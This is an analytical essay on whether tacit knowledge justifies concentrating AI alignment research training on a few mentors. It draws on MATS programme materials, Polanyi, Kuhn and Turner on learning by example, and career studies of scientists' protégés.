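# Tacit Knowledge and Apprenticeship as a Defense of Concentrated Mentorship in Alignment Research

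## The argument, and how alignment researchers are trained

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. The field is young, and researchers disagree about its central problem. Most work within an agenda, a research programme with its own target problem, methods and standard of progress. The alignment researcher Richard Ngo described several in *AGI safety career advice* (2023). Scalable oversight uses strong models to help produce better reward signals, the scores developers use to train other models. Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of neural networks to explain their behaviour. Alignment theory looks for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI.

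Each agenda rests on a framing, a set of assumptions about what the problem is and what counts as progress. Someone who works on scalable oversight usually assumes that much of the danger comes from people being unable to judge what a strong system has done. An interpretability researcher is more likely to think that studying a system's inputs and outputs will never be enough, and that one has to look inside it. Two competent people with these framings can read the same experiment and disagree about whether it brought a solution closer.

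Newcomers come to alignment research agendas largely through people who already work on them, and few experienced researchers have time to teach. One defense of this arrangement is that research is a craft, which beginners learn by working beside someone who already knows it. If so, training competent researchers may require relying on a small circle of mentors. The defense depends on whether the craft carries over when a researcher moves to a different agenda, and on whether learning through personal contact requires having few mentors.

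### How a newcomer learns the work

A newcomer can begin alone. Ngo recommends working through a published guide to mechanistic interpretability and replicating papers, which teach people to implement algorithms, debug experiments and interpret results. He thinks first-year undergraduate mathematics is enough to start, and that coding skill matters much more. He grants that people occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advises anyone who tries it to choose research with fast feedback. Getting clear results within a day lets researchers catch some of the mistakes a mentor would otherwise correct.

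Many then apply for a mentored fellowship, such as MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), the programme this report discusses most. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, each scholar works with a mentor for about one to two hours a week, with more frequent messages in between. The two usually choose a research direction together. About a month in, the scholar writes a plan that describes a threat model (an account of how AI might do serious harm), how the project would help, and what it will deliver. MATS wants its scholars to gain depth in one specialism, breadth across the field's agendas, and taste. It says they have far more contact with one another than with their mentors. Scholars therefore spend less time with a mentor than the word "apprenticeship" suggests, and anyone who credits a fellowship's results to close contact with a master has to account for how few hours that contact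 lasted.

A doctorate or a job offers longer exposure. Ngo suggests working in a professor's laboratory or interning at an AI company, provided the supervisor would welcome work relevant to alignment. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019) describes a similar path in science, engineering and medicine generally, in which students build up tacit and disciplinary knowledge over years of training and then move into practice, traditionally under someone more senior.

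Jobs in the field are hard to get without a mentor's recommendation. MATS Research, the organisation behind the fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Its *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* identifies the dominant hiring signal as direct experience of working with a candidate, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. Either outweighs credentials, interviews and even publications. A fellowship mentor is therefore both a teacher and a referee. This complicates any argument based on career outcomes, because a former fellow may get a post through the reference rather than skill, and a skilled person who learned alone may have nobody to vouch for them.

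Some trainees who succeed become mentors themselves. Alex Cloud went through the sixth MATS cohort and now mentors in the programme alongside Alex Turner, according to their *Apply for Alignment Mentorship from TurnTrout and Alex Cloud*. This kind of chain, from mentor to trainee to the trainee's own trainees, is a lineage.

### The defense in five premises

Tacit knowledge is knowledge or ability that passes between people through personal contact but has not been, or cannot be, put into words, diagrams or instructions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous, and the sociologist Harry Collins gave it roughly this sense in his studies of laboratories. A good manual may later replace apprenticeship if the knowledge simply hasn't been written down yet, but not if it can't be.

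The defense applies the idea of tacit knowledge to three abilities. Research taste is the set of intuitions that guide a researcher's choice of problems, experiments and explanations when feedback is slow. *Research Taste* (Raemon, patrickdward and Robertson) defines it more briefly as the intuition that leads researchers to productive questions. Experimental craft is practical skill in running experiments and judging whether a result is real. Conceptual judgment is skill in framing problems and weighing arguments when no experiment can yet settle the question. Transfer means using any of these abilities, learned while working on one research agenda, in work on another.

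The argument then runs as follows.

1. The skills that matter most in alignment research are tacit.
2. Tacit skills pass from person to person mainly through close contact.
3. Few people in the field have these skills.
4. Training should therefore be concentrated on those few people as mentors.
5. The skills carry over to other agendas, so the field loses little diversity by training newcomers this way.

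The full argument is a reconstruction from claims that different people make for different purposes. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, comes closest to making it. In *The Apprentice Experiment* (2021), he announced that he had taken on an apprentice, partly because many key skills are "illegible", meaning so ingrained that a teacher would not notice them, let alone explain them. He says such skills pass most easily through demonstration, attempts by the student and feedback, ideally every day. He therefore claims that the skills are tacit and that teaching them requires contact, but he draws no conclusion about how many mentors the field should have.

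In the comments under the same post, Wentworth distinguishes two ways a mentor can help. The first is to save the student time by spotting mistakes and dead ends that the student would eventually have found alone, with the help of a textbook or a project. The second is to pass on what the mentor cannot articulate, which Wentworth thinks is possible basically only through one-to-one contact. Only the second supports the strong form of the defense. It is hard for an outsider to tell which kind of help a student received, because a student who improves quickly under a mentor looks much the same in either case.

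Wentworth's own trial illustrates the difficulty. By working with his apprentice he noticed particular gaps, such as a missing habit of thinking through prototypical examples, and he then wrote exercises to fill them. Contact was what revealed the gap, but once he had seen it he could put part of the remedy on paper. The skill had been tacit in the soft sense. (He also reports that the practice loop on hard problems "never really properly got going", so the trial does not show much about how well apprenticeship works.)

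Other sources support the same two premises less firmly. *Domains involving tacit knowledge often rely on apprenticeship*, by the software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak, makes the general case, giving research and design as fields that people struggle to learn from videos or books. MATS Research calls research taste perhaps the most essential and elusive skill to cultivate, but it reserves the word "tacit" for governance work, where it refers to knowledge of how government institutions behave. Neel Nanda, who mentors interpretability researchers at MATS, explains in *My Research Process* that taste is slow to learn because its feedback loops are slow. This is a different reason for wanting a mentor, since a skill with slow feedback could be entirely explicit and still take years to learn alone. Anyone able to judge a beginner's ideas quickly and accurately would help.

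The premise that few people have the skills has the widest support, though the sources mostly make the narrower claim that mentoring is in short supply. Ngo writes that "alignment is mentorship-constrained", MATS described itself in 2023 as bottlenecked on mentor time, and MATS Research found a shortage of senior people able to supervise. Supervisors' time could be scarce even if a fair number of people have the skill, because those people may be busy. Ngo adds that most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on alignment, and that a newcomer's best option may lie outside the field. If he is right, general research ability is much less scarce than the defense requires, and only the part specific to alignment remains scarce.

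It is also unclear who the few are. Ngo thinks newcomers overrate some lines of work, including Wentworth's research on natural abstractions, the idea that different minds tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. Wentworth was a MATS mentor that same summer. In a craft with a tangible product, such as violin-making, outsiders can choose a master by listening to the instruments. Alignment has no such test for its more conceptual work, so concentrating training on people with good judgment partly means deciding whose framing to trust.

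No source claims as a general rule that scarcity justifies concentrating mentorship, and some of their claims count against it. MATS Research reports that each senior researcher can mentor only a limited number of juniors before quality falls, and says its priority is to develop people who will eventually mentor others. When MATS allots places, an experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one gets any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth. This is a problem for the defense on its own terms, because the closer the contact a skill requires, the fewer newcomers one person can train well, and the sooner a growing field needs more mentors.

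The claim that research skill transfers between agendas has partial support. Wentworth argues that problems nobody yet understands resemble one another, whatever field they come from, and that broad skills matter more for them than specialised knowledge. He meant his apprentice to practise mostly outside alignment, which makes sense only if the skill transfers. Nanda, by contrast, warns that research taste often translates poorly from other fields and can bring counterproductive habits. His warning is about moving between fields, though, and two agendas within alignment may be closer to each other than physics is to machine learning. The conclusion that the field therefore loses little diversity comes from the reconstruction of the argument. Transfer alone would not establish it, because a researcher who is able to work on another agenda may never see a reason to.

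### Few mentors, few agendas, few employers

Complaints about concentration in alignment training conflate at least three kinds of concentration. A few mentors may train a large share of newcomers. Newcomers may learn from many people who all work on the same few agendas. Or a few employers may run most of the places where people can learn or practise the work.

A small group of mentors can still cover many research agendas. In summer 2023, MATS had 15 mentors for 60 scholars, but those mentors represented about a dozen agendas because the programme chose them as a portfolio of "research bets" in case some failed. A field with a hundred mentors and one agenda would be much narrower. Counting agendas can still overstate diversity, since most scholars may choose the same two or three. The count can also leave out who decides which agendas are offered. MATS acknowledged that its choice of mentors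 depended partly on its funders' preferences.

Alignment jobs are concentrated at a few employers partly for reasons other than mentorship. According to MATS Research, building safety measures into commercial AI systems "cannot be studied outside frontier labs" because it means improving one aspect of a model's behaviour without worsening others in a live product. The labs fill many jobs in this area with their own engineers. Outsiders lack access to the systems, and mentoring elsewhere would not provide it.

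Even if every premise were true, the defense would justify only the concentration of mentors. It gives no reason to prefer few agendas, and its claim about transfer is meant to excuse any narrowing of agendas that occurs as a side effect.

### The rival worry

The opposing view is that newcomers take on their mentor's framing along with the skill. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the alignment company Conjecture, argues that learning the field from current conceptual researchers leads people to internalise "ontological commitments", or assumptions about what sort of things the problem is made of. On this view, early mentorship shapes how they see the problem and makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach.

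The company's remedy was Refine, a three-month incubator for five people. Participants spent two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on how alignment research makes progress, then ten weeks producing ideas and getting criticism. The mentor was to be a generalist who could see value and faults in almost any approach, and at the start there was only one. Mentorship was therefore more concentrated in Refine than in MATS, even though Refine was designed to widen the range of agendas. Conjecture's *What I learned running Refine* said that no further cohort was planned, partly because doing it properly would take more effort and partly because MATS was doing well at scaling up conceptual research. Neither reason concerns whether generalist mentors pass on fewer assumptions.

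MATS takes a version of this worry seriously. It tells scholars to "download but don't defer" when they learn their mentors' models of the problem, mixes people from different research streams in housing and discussion groups, and has let several scholars switch mentors. These measures seem better at preventing deference than at keeping scholars from inheriting a mentor's framing. A scholar who defers knows whose opinion it is and can be told to question it, but a framing absorbed along with the craft may not feel like an opinion. Daily argument with peers from other streams seems more likely to correct this, and the AFFINE seminar, a retreat built on peer tutoring and what AFFINE calls "frame-finding", goes further in that direction.

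The worry is hard to test because trainees can come to share a framing without getting it from a mentor. They can pick it up from reading. Conjecture thought that AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, strongly reflected Ngo's own commitments, so replacing mentors with reading lists would not remove the problem. Resemblance between mentor and trainee may also come from selection. MATS mentors screen their own applicants, and applicants presumably favour mentors whose view of the problem already appeals to them. Selection may also begin earlier, with which problems get support. *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* claims that the most important problems tend to be illegible and so attract less funding and mentorship. If that is right, newcomers would cluster on the other problems regardless of how any individual mentor influenced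 their thinking.

Philosophical argument can test whether some skill must remain unspoken, and career statistics can show whether trainees do better on their mentor's topic or away from it. Practitioners' accounts can describe what the skill consists of, and programme records can show what trainees believe they gained and from whom. One group's change of agenda can show whether skill can outlast a particular framing of the research, and tests on language models can measure how much of taste was already in the written record.

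## Philosophical arguments: Polanyi and Kuhn on learning by example

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, thought the usual accounts of scientific method left out most of what scientists do. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) writes that no rules explain how a scientist finds a good idea for starting an inquiry, and that no firm rules exist for verifying or refuting the answer. His argument applies to research taste and much of conceptual judgment, and if he is right, nobody could write a complete manual for either.

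### Knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi's explanation, in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), begins with two ways of being aware of something. A woman hammering in a nail watches the nail, which has her focal awareness. She also feels the handle press against her palm and uses that feeling to guide the next stroke, but she seems to feel the head of the hammer hitting the nail. Polanyi calls her awareness of the handle subsidiary, meaning that she relies on it to attend to something else. If she starts thinking about her palm, she will probably hit the nail badly, much as a pianist who starts watching his own fingers may have to stop playing.

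Skilled people often give poor instructions because they rely on clues they aren't focusing on. As Polanyi famously wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), "we can know more than we can tell".

A skill can stay tacit for the person who has it even when someone else can describe it completely. Polanyi's example is cycling. A cyclist who begins to fall steers into the fall, and for a given tilt the sharpness of her curve should vary inversely with the square of her speed. A physicist can write down this rule, but hardly any cyclists know it, and knowing it wouldn't keep them upright.

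Connoisseurship is the corresponding skill in perception, the ability to tell kinds and qualities apart without being able to list the signs. Wine tasters and doctors both have it. Polanyi describes a medical student watching a radiologist discuss chest X-rays with his assistants. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some blotches, and suspects the experts of making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the lungs, then scars, infections and signs of acute disease. He learns the vocabulary and learns to read the images at the same time, since neither makes sense without the other. Polanyi adds that connoisseurship survives in science only where nobody has managed to replace it with measurement, which makes it provisional.

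Polanyi argues that an art that nobody can specify in detail can't be taught by prescription. It can pass only by example from master to apprentice, so it spreads no further than personal contact. He points to Stradivari's violins, which later makers with microscopes and chemistry could not reproduce. He also claims that universities around the world taught the contents of science well while many still lacked the art of research. Research centres overseas, he says, depended on young scientists training in Europe or on European scientists emigrating. His account of universities and research centres is an observer's impression, and he doesn't separate the effect of apprenticeship from that of having good colleagues or an established reputation.

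The argument also doesn't show that a skill that can't be taught by prescription can be learned only from a master. Practice with quick feedback can teach such a skill too. Most children learn to cycle without studying a master cyclist, because the bicycle wobbles as soon as they get it wrong. A master matters more where feedback is slow or ambiguous, so Polanyi's case is stronger for research taste than for much of experimental craft, where a badly run experiment may fail the same afternoon.

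Personal contact may not be necessary even for learning taste. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Polanyi remarks that chess players enter into a master's way of thinking by replaying his games, which they can do long after the master has died. The example still fits Polanyi's view that rules are not enough, because a record of moves is not a list of rules.

### Trust before judgment

The passage in Polanyi's account that bears most on independence comes from *Personal Knowledge* and is reproduced in Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority*. It begins, "To learn by example is to submit to authority." An apprentice can't assess the master's way of working, because that takes the skill he has come to learn. The master can't fully justify it either, since he follows some rules without knowing them. If the apprentice copied only what the master had justified, he would miss those rules. He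 has to imitate the master's whole way of working on trust, and he picks up the rules without noticing.

An apprentice would presumably pick up the master's mistakes in the same way as the master's skills. A beginner can't tell a habit that makes the work good from one that does nothing for it, and Polanyi offers no way to tell them apart at that stage. By the time the apprentice can judge, many of his standards have come from the master. MATS scholars are advised not to defer to their mentors, but on Polanyi's account they can follow that advice only for what a mentor says aloud. Imitating a mentor's way of working while holding back from it is much harder, and Polanyi thinks a person who holds back won't learn it.

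Polanyi (1962) argues in *The Republic of Science* that science teaches its orthodoxy as a guide, so that novices can eventually make their own contact with reality and find independent grounds for opposing their teachers' views. This is believable in chemistry, where a reaction can fail even when the master expected it to work. Conceptual alignment work often concerns AI systems that don't exist yet, so a trainee has much less evidence with which to challenge the master.

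### Authority among neighbours

*The Republic of Science* is mainly about how independent researchers coordinate. Polanyi compares them to people assembling a giant jigsaw puzzle. Helpers who each take a share of the pieces and work apart achieve little, and a group directed by one person can do no better than that person could alone. The helpers work fastest when they are in sight of one another and each responds to the piece someone else has just placed.

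Researchers also need common standards, and nobody understands enough of science to set them for everyone. Polanyi observes that each scientist can usually judge some work just outside his own speciality. These areas of competence overlap, forming chains from astronomy to medicine, and scientists agree on standards with those in neighbouring fields. Some scientists have more influence than others, but they all hold authority over one another, and a novice who becomes independent no longer has a superior.

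Polanyi illustrates this authority with an episode from 1947. Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms hitting a metal wire seemed to give it energies of up to a hundred electron volts, which would have been revolutionary. The physicists Polanyi asked could find no fault in the experiments but didn't bother to repeat them, and he thinks they were right not to. Defenders of apprenticeship have this kind of conceptual judgment in mind, a sound verdict that nobody could give the reason for. But the physicists' agreement is reassuring only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If they had all learned their sense of the plausible from one teacher, their agreement would have been little better evidence than one physicist's opinion.

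The essay is therefore a direct argument against giving a few people authority over what a field works on, but only an indirect one against having a few people train its members. Polanyi says that the methods of inquiry pass by "the affiliation of apprentices to a master", and that newcomers join the tradition "at a great variety of widely disparate points". If most newcomers join through the same few mentors, the field has fewer such points, and its members are less able to check one another.

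Alignment research may fall short of Polanyi's republic of science in two more ways. Its neighbourhoods may not overlap enough, because a theorist and an interpretability researcher who disagree about what counts as progress can't easily vouch for each other's work. And a trainee can still depend on a mentor after the training ends, because employers rely heavily on the mentor's recommendation.

However, Polanyi did not favour variety for its own sake. In 1945 British officials asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped compile the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. He thought a university should appoint the most eminent person it could get, whatever that person's speciality. Manchester had filled its chair of physics this way, and four successive professors worked on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic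 rays, each a rare subject at the time.

A programme that took this advice would choose the best mentors available and accept whatever research agendas they brought. The defense recommends something close to this, whereas MATS chooses mentors as a portfolio of research bets. But Polanyi was relying on many universities to make such choices separately and in competition. When one programme trains a large share of a field, fewer outsiders can make up for its mistakes.

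### Kuhn's exemplars

Thomas Kuhn, a physicist who became a historian of science, took up Polanyi's idea of tacit knowledge and gave a more exact account of how students acquire it. His word "paradigm" is often used for a whole scientific outlook, but in the 1969 postscript to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* he also used it for an exemplar, a concrete problem with a solution that a scientific community accepts as a model. Students meet exemplars in laboratories, examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters.

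Kuhn starts from a complaint common among physics students, who read a chapter, feel they understand it perfectly, and then can't do the problems. Newton's second law states that force equals mass times acceleration, but it doesn't tell them what to write down. For a falling stone the law becomes

mg = m · d²s/dt²

where m is the mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, s the distance fallen and t the time. For a simple pendulum it becomes

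mg sin θ = −ml · d²θ/dt²

where l is the length of the string and θ its angle from the vertical. For a gyroscope the family resemblance is harder still to spot.

The student has to learn to see a new problem as like one he has already solved. Once he sees the likeness, he can attach the symbols in a way that has worked before. After enough problems, he has acquired what Kuhn calls a "time-tested and group-licensed way of seeing".

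In *Kuhn's Paradigms*, Kindi contrasts Kuhn's exemplars with grammar drills. A pupil who learns to conjugate from one verb could have used another verb or looked up the rule, so the particular example is dispensable. Kuhn's exemplars are closer to common-law precedents, which judges extend from case to case.

Kuhn's account gives the strongest theoretical reason to expect students to acquire skill and framing together. For Kuhn, a student's ability to solve problems consists largely of seeing certain situations as alike. Seeing them as alike already involves a view of what the situations are made of and what would count as a solution, so the student acquires an outlook while learning to solve problems, rather than adding it later to a neutral ability.

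Alignment has few solved problems that everyone accepts as examples to follow, so newcomers probably get their exemplars from whichever research agenda trains them. Interpretability papers that newcomers replicate work a little like the problems at the end of a textbook chapter. A trainee who has replicated a dozen of them is likely to ask which internal computation produced a model's misbehaviour, and learning to ask that question includes learning interpretability's framing of the problem.

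Kuhn also gives a reason to doubt that such people could easily change places. He says a scientist may accept all the arguments for a new theory and still use it like a foreigner in a foreign environment. If alignment agendas differ as much as Kuhn's rival theories did, a researcher could sincerely change his mind about which agenda is best and remain mediocre at the new one. But the agendas may not differ that much. Researchers on several of them train and test the same kinds of language model, and skills such as debugging code and setting up control experiments seem useful on most of them. Kuhn's account applies more to research taste and conceptual judgment, which consist mostly of recognising the right problem.

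Kuhn's historical example complicates the case for apprenticeship. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to the same height on another, and he came to see this motion as similar to the swing of a pendulum with all its mass at a point. Christiaan Huygens solved the harder case of a solid pendulum by treating it as a collection of Galileo's point pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli then worked out how fast water flows from a hole in a tank by seeing that the flow resembled Huygens's pendulum. Huygens was twelve when Galileo died, and Bernoulli was born after Huygens's death, so neither trained under the man whose work he extended.

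So neither man learned his exemplar in person from its author. Both had teachers in mathematics and mechanics, and perhaps they could not have used the written solutions without them. Still, a way of seeing passed from Galileo to Huygens to Bernoulli without an apprenticeship between any two of them, and each time it carried over to a new kind of problem. All three worked on mechanics, so their success is stronger evidence of transfer between problems than between framings.

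### Is anything passed on at all?

The social theorist Stephen Turner (not the MATS mentor Alex Turner) was drawn to Polanyi's ideas and set out to contribute to the theory of tradition, but ended up arguing that the standard versions of it should be abandoned. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) observes that Polanyi's tacit knowledge and Kuhn's paradigm both depend on tying skill to presupposition. He thinks neither idea explains how several people could acquire the same hidden thing.

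Turner's *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (2013) restates the objection. People who believe in shared tacit knowledge usually reason that if a group's members do something together that they couldn't do without a common framework, they must have one. Turner replies that each member may need something tacit without everyone needing the same thing. For everyone to have the same thing, there would have to be a way to copy it. Ordinary explicit communication is full of errors, and copying a complicated unspoken framework would require a far more accurate process, which Turner calls "little short of magical".

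He proposes habit instead. A learner tries something, gets a response, adjusts, and in time develops his own habits that produce an acceptable performance. Training can make people's performances similar, but their underlying habits may still differ.

Suppose two trainees under the same mentor both learn to distrust results that look too clean. One has come to suspect that test questions leaked into the training data, while the other has absorbed the mentor's dislike of a particular type of benchmark. They give the same answer on every case that comes up, so their mentor approves of both. When they move to another agenda with different benchmarks, only one still has a useful instinct, and neither they nor their mentor could have said in advance which. On Turner's account, a good record on the mentor's own problems is therefore weak evidence that a skill will carry over.

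His objection weakens both the defense and the rival worry. If each learner builds his own habits, nobody simply receives a master's judgment, or a complete framing, by sitting beside him. Turner (2007), in *Practice Relativism*, grants that practices are hard to criticise because they are largely tacit, but denies that tacitness alone is enough to lead people to irreconcilable conclusions. That result also requires assuming that practices are conceptual or normative, and he thinks nothing forces us to assume this.

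Trainees of one mentor could differ a good deal in their tacit knowledge and still spend the next decade on the same kind of project. A field narrows when its members choose similar problems and accept similar evidence, and even Turner thinks training can make such performances alike.

### Replies to Turner

Several of Turner's critics give up the hidden object and look for the common element elsewhere. According to Turner, the philosopher Theodore Schatzki holds that a practice consists of doings and sayings that hang together, which does not require complete sharing among the participants. Joseph Rouse, another philosopher, treats a practice as normative because it divides actions into correct and incorrect ones. Andrew Pickering, who studies science, finds the continuity in the equipment that people keep using together.

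Turner discusses an example that fits Pickering's idea. American Indians became skilled riders after horses arrived from Europe, and they may have worked out how to ride with little or no help from European riding traditions. Access to models, code and computing power could similarly lead people to develop alignment skills that no current mentor has. But a newcomer who wanted the skills that mentors already have would still have to get them from somewhere.

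Defenders of Polanyi accept less of the objection. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998), a review of Turner's book, agrees that a practice is not a mysterious collective object but calls his alternative "needlessly atomistic" because it explains practices only through individual habits. Turner also sets a very high standard when he says that people must acquire something without error to really share it. An apprentice's judgment only needs to be close enough to his master's for him to do good work, and the medical student who learns to find scars on a lung has come close enough, however he does it.

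Harry Collins goes furthest in the other direction, holding that one important kind of tacit knowledge, which he calls collective, belongs to societies rather than individuals. In *Knowledge and what it says on the tin*, a reply to a different critic, Collins (2016) compares societies to tins of paint that colour anyone dipped in them. He says his grandchildren in England will become English speakers without setting out to learn the language, while an adult who wants to be fluent in French should live among French people. He also says that an Italian restaurant run by new immigrants will keep its quality for a generation at most before the surrounding society changes it.

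Turner (2013), in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, replies that Collins has evidence only of people interacting and mistakes it for evidence of a collective fact. Turner seems right that the examples don't settle where knowledge resides. Children could become fluent through many separate corrections, without anything collective existing beyond the speakers themselves.

The disagreement between Collins and Turner may not matter much for training researchers. Collins thinks people learn by immersion in a community, and Turner thinks they learn through feedback from other people and from the world. Neither account gives one master a privileged place. If Collins is right, spending an hour or two a week with an excellent mentor is a little like learning French from one French speaker, and the other scholars in the building may matter more than the mentor, as long as they aren't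 all beginners.

### Contact with whom, and with how many

A fairly modest case for contact remains after these objections. A learner who faces slow or ambiguous feedback needs examples of good work and someone to correct his attempts, and a list of rules cannot replace them. Polanyi, Kuhn, Collins and Turner could all accept this. Polanyi's stronger claim, that the examples must come from a master in person, is hard to reconcile with the chess players who replay old games and with Kuhn's history of mechanics.

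Even the stronger claim would not show that mentors should be few, because every apprentice could need a master without all apprentices needing the same few. Polanyi's point about submitting to authority concerns one apprentice and the person he is imitating, so it is compatible with a thousand apprentices trusting several hundred different masters, or with one apprentice trusting three masters in turn. Learning from several masters in turn might suit alignment, since someone who has imitated two people with incompatible habits has at least noticed that the habits are optional. It would also take more mentor time, and if Polanyi is right that a way of working takes long imitation to acquire, a trainee who switches too early may not learn any master's way properly.

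The case for few mentors has to rest on a scarcity of people with the skill, and Polanyi's work partly supports that case and partly weakens it. An art that spreads only through personal contact spreads slowly, so a young field would have to start from the few people who have it. But Polanyi also says that students of chemistry, biology and medicine pick up skill and connoisseurship in practical courses, where one instructor usually serves many students. The radiologist in his example taught by talking to his assistants while others listened. Polanyi also describes research spreading overseas from Europe through apprentices and masters who moved away and set up their own centres.

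The right number of mentors for a field therefore depends on quantities that none of these philosophers tried to estimate, including how many people one mentor can train before the training gets worse, how long a trainee takes to become a competent mentor, and how much newcomers lose by learning from a good mentor rather than one of the best.

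## Career statistics: do protégés gain by staying on their mentor's topic?

Career records offer a rough way to check whether research skill carries over from one topic to another. If a mentor passes on a general ability to choose problems and judge results, protégés who move to other topics should do at least as well as those who stay, but if the skill works only within the mentor's framing, they should do worse. Several groups of researchers have linked university records of who supervised whom to publications, grants and prizes for tens of thousands of scientists.

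A topic, however, is much narrower than a framing. A biochemist who switches from her supervisor's enzyme to another may keep all his assumptions about how to study enzymes. A protégé whose skills transfer to a new topic within an established science might therefore still fail at a harder move, such as from interpretability to alignment theory.

### Students of future prizewinners

Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. These scientists published 1,167,518 papers between 1960 and 2017. The main difficulty was that talented students seek out talented mentors, so a leading scientist's students would probably do well even if he taught them nothing. Assigning students to mentors at random would separate the effect of training from that of selection, but it might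 harm the students' careers.

Ma and colleagues grouped mentors who matched on eleven attributes, including discipline, publications, citations, number of students and university rank. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. They compared the mentors' careers only up to that prize, so the public record gave prospective students little reason to prefer the future winner. Ma and colleagues assume that the future winners already had a hidden skill in producing and communicating outstanding research, and they ask whether the winners' students did better than the other mentors' students.

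Protégés of future prizewinners did do better, although retellings of the result differ on how much. Among protégés who graduated at least ten years before the prize, those of future winners were 5.7 times as likely to win a prize themselves. This is probably the source of the "almost six times" figure, but it is a raw comparison. In a regression, which estimates the link with one factor while holding others fixed, the ratio was 2.1. The corresponding estimates were 1.4 for election to the US National Academy of Sciences and 1.5 for becoming a "superstar", meaning someone with a prize, Academy membership and citations in the top quarter of the field.

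The adjusted figures could be too low because the regression holds the protégé's own citations fixed, and a mentor who improves a protégé's research presumably also raises those citations.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether the two groups of protégés were initially equally able. Both groups took first jobs at universities of almost identical rank and later supervised similar numbers of students, and IQ scores for a sample of them showed no difference. This makes it less likely that future prizewinners simply attracted abler students, but doesn't rule it out. Students can judge a scientist's work by hearing him speak, reading his papers closely or asking around, and those who recognise an outstanding research programme ten years before a prize committee does may already have good research taste.

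A mentor who wins a prize can also nominate former students for one long after their training ends, and his opinion of them carries more weight. Restricting the comparison to people who graduated ten years before the prize excludes students who chose him because they expected him to win, but it doesn't remove the effect of this later help.

The result most relevant to transfer is that protégés did better the more their topics differed from their mentor's, and the smaller the share of their papers they wrote with him. Ma and colleagues offer tacit knowledge as "a possible account". On this account, future prizewinners passed on skills such as selecting problems and framing questions, which their protégés could apply to new topics. The defense of concentrated mentorship relies on almost exactly this claim.

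Ma and colleagues worked from career records, so they could not see skills passing from one person to another. Their results would look the same if future prizewinners were unusually good at teaching explicit methods or gave their students more freedom to find a good topic.

The link with coauthorship may also partly reflect career length. Ma and colleagues calculate the share of papers written with the mentor over the protégé's whole body of work. People who leave research soon after the doctorate have usually written most of their few papers with their mentor. A longer career gives a protégé time to publish many more without the mentor, which lowers the share regardless of what the mentor taught. Topic distance could have the same weakness, since people change topics as they age and successful people have longer to do so. Holding citations and number of coauthors fixed probably removes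 some of this effect, but not necessarily all.

Mentors themselves seem to see protégés who follow their path as more successful. Ma and colleagues cite an older survey in which 62 highly productive mentors were asked about their most successful protégés and overwhelmingly named people whose careers were essentially identical to their own. If alignment mentors have the same tendency, it could reduce the field's diversity, because employers rely heavily on their recommendations, and a trainee who did well on another agenda might get less credit than one who stayed.

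### Faculty who stayed close

Ding, Liu and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance*. They followed 11,289 biomedical scientists who trained with 5,632 advisors at US universities between 1985 and 2009 and then became faculty with their own laboratories. They used publication records to estimate how much each scientist's research overlapped with the advisor's, and compared the overlap with the scientist's first ten years of independent work.

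Scientists with more overlap were more likely to win an R01, the US National Institutes of Health's standard grant for an investigator's own project. They also won more of these grants and more money, published more papers, and received more citations. The funding result looks more secure than the citation result. Another version of the paper covers 15,271 scientists who trained between 1972 and 2009. Using several measures of overlap, Ding and colleagues again found a consistent link with funding and publications, but they called the evidence on scientific impact weak.

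They considered that staying close might help an advisee absorb more of the advisor's tacit knowledge or benefit from the advisor's reputation. It might also hurt, by making the advisee look less independent or putting the two in competition.

If advisees who stay on their advisor's topic benefit by borrowing the advisor's status, the benefit should be larger when the advisor is famous. Ding and colleagues tested this by comparing scientists who had trained under the same advisor. They also examined what happened when an advisor received a major award, because advisees can't control its timing. In both tests, the advantage of topic overlap shrank as the advisor's status rose.

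This is good evidence that borrowed status doesn't explain the advantage. It is weaker evidence that tacit knowledge does, because it mainly counts against a competing explanation. An advisee who stays close to the advisor's topic can also keep using the advisor's cell lines, equipment and written protocols, and may know which questions will soon be answerable. Any of these could bring in a grant sooner. Ding and colleagues also compared fields of different maturity, presumably because less of a young field's knowledge is in textbooks, and they interpreted the combined results as favouring tacit transfer. But few other laboratories in a young field have the right equipment, so access to the advisor's equipment could also matter more there.

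The sample includes only people who obtained faculty posts, which could bias the result in either direction. If hiring committees dislike candidates who seem to be copies of their advisors, those who were hired anyway must have been unusually strong, and overlap would look more beneficial than it is. The bias would run the other way if leaving the advisor's topic makes a job harder to get, because the leavers who were hired would then be the strong ones. Records of people who became faculty can't show which happened.

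Ding and colleagues found no link between a scientist's overlap with their advisor and how disruptive the scientist's early papers were. A paper is usually considered disruptive to the extent that later papers cite it without also citing the older work it built on. The finding could somewhat reassure someone worried that close apprenticeship makes research derivative, but it also doesn't support the idea that independence makes early research more original.

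### Could both be right?

The two studies could both be right if staying close helps early in a career and moving away helps later. Grants and papers in the first ten years are early rewards, while prizes and Academy membership usually come much later. Ma and colleagues also found that for roughly the first decade after graduation, students of future prizewinners averaged 28 citations a year, against 37 for students of the matched mentors, but that the order then reversed.

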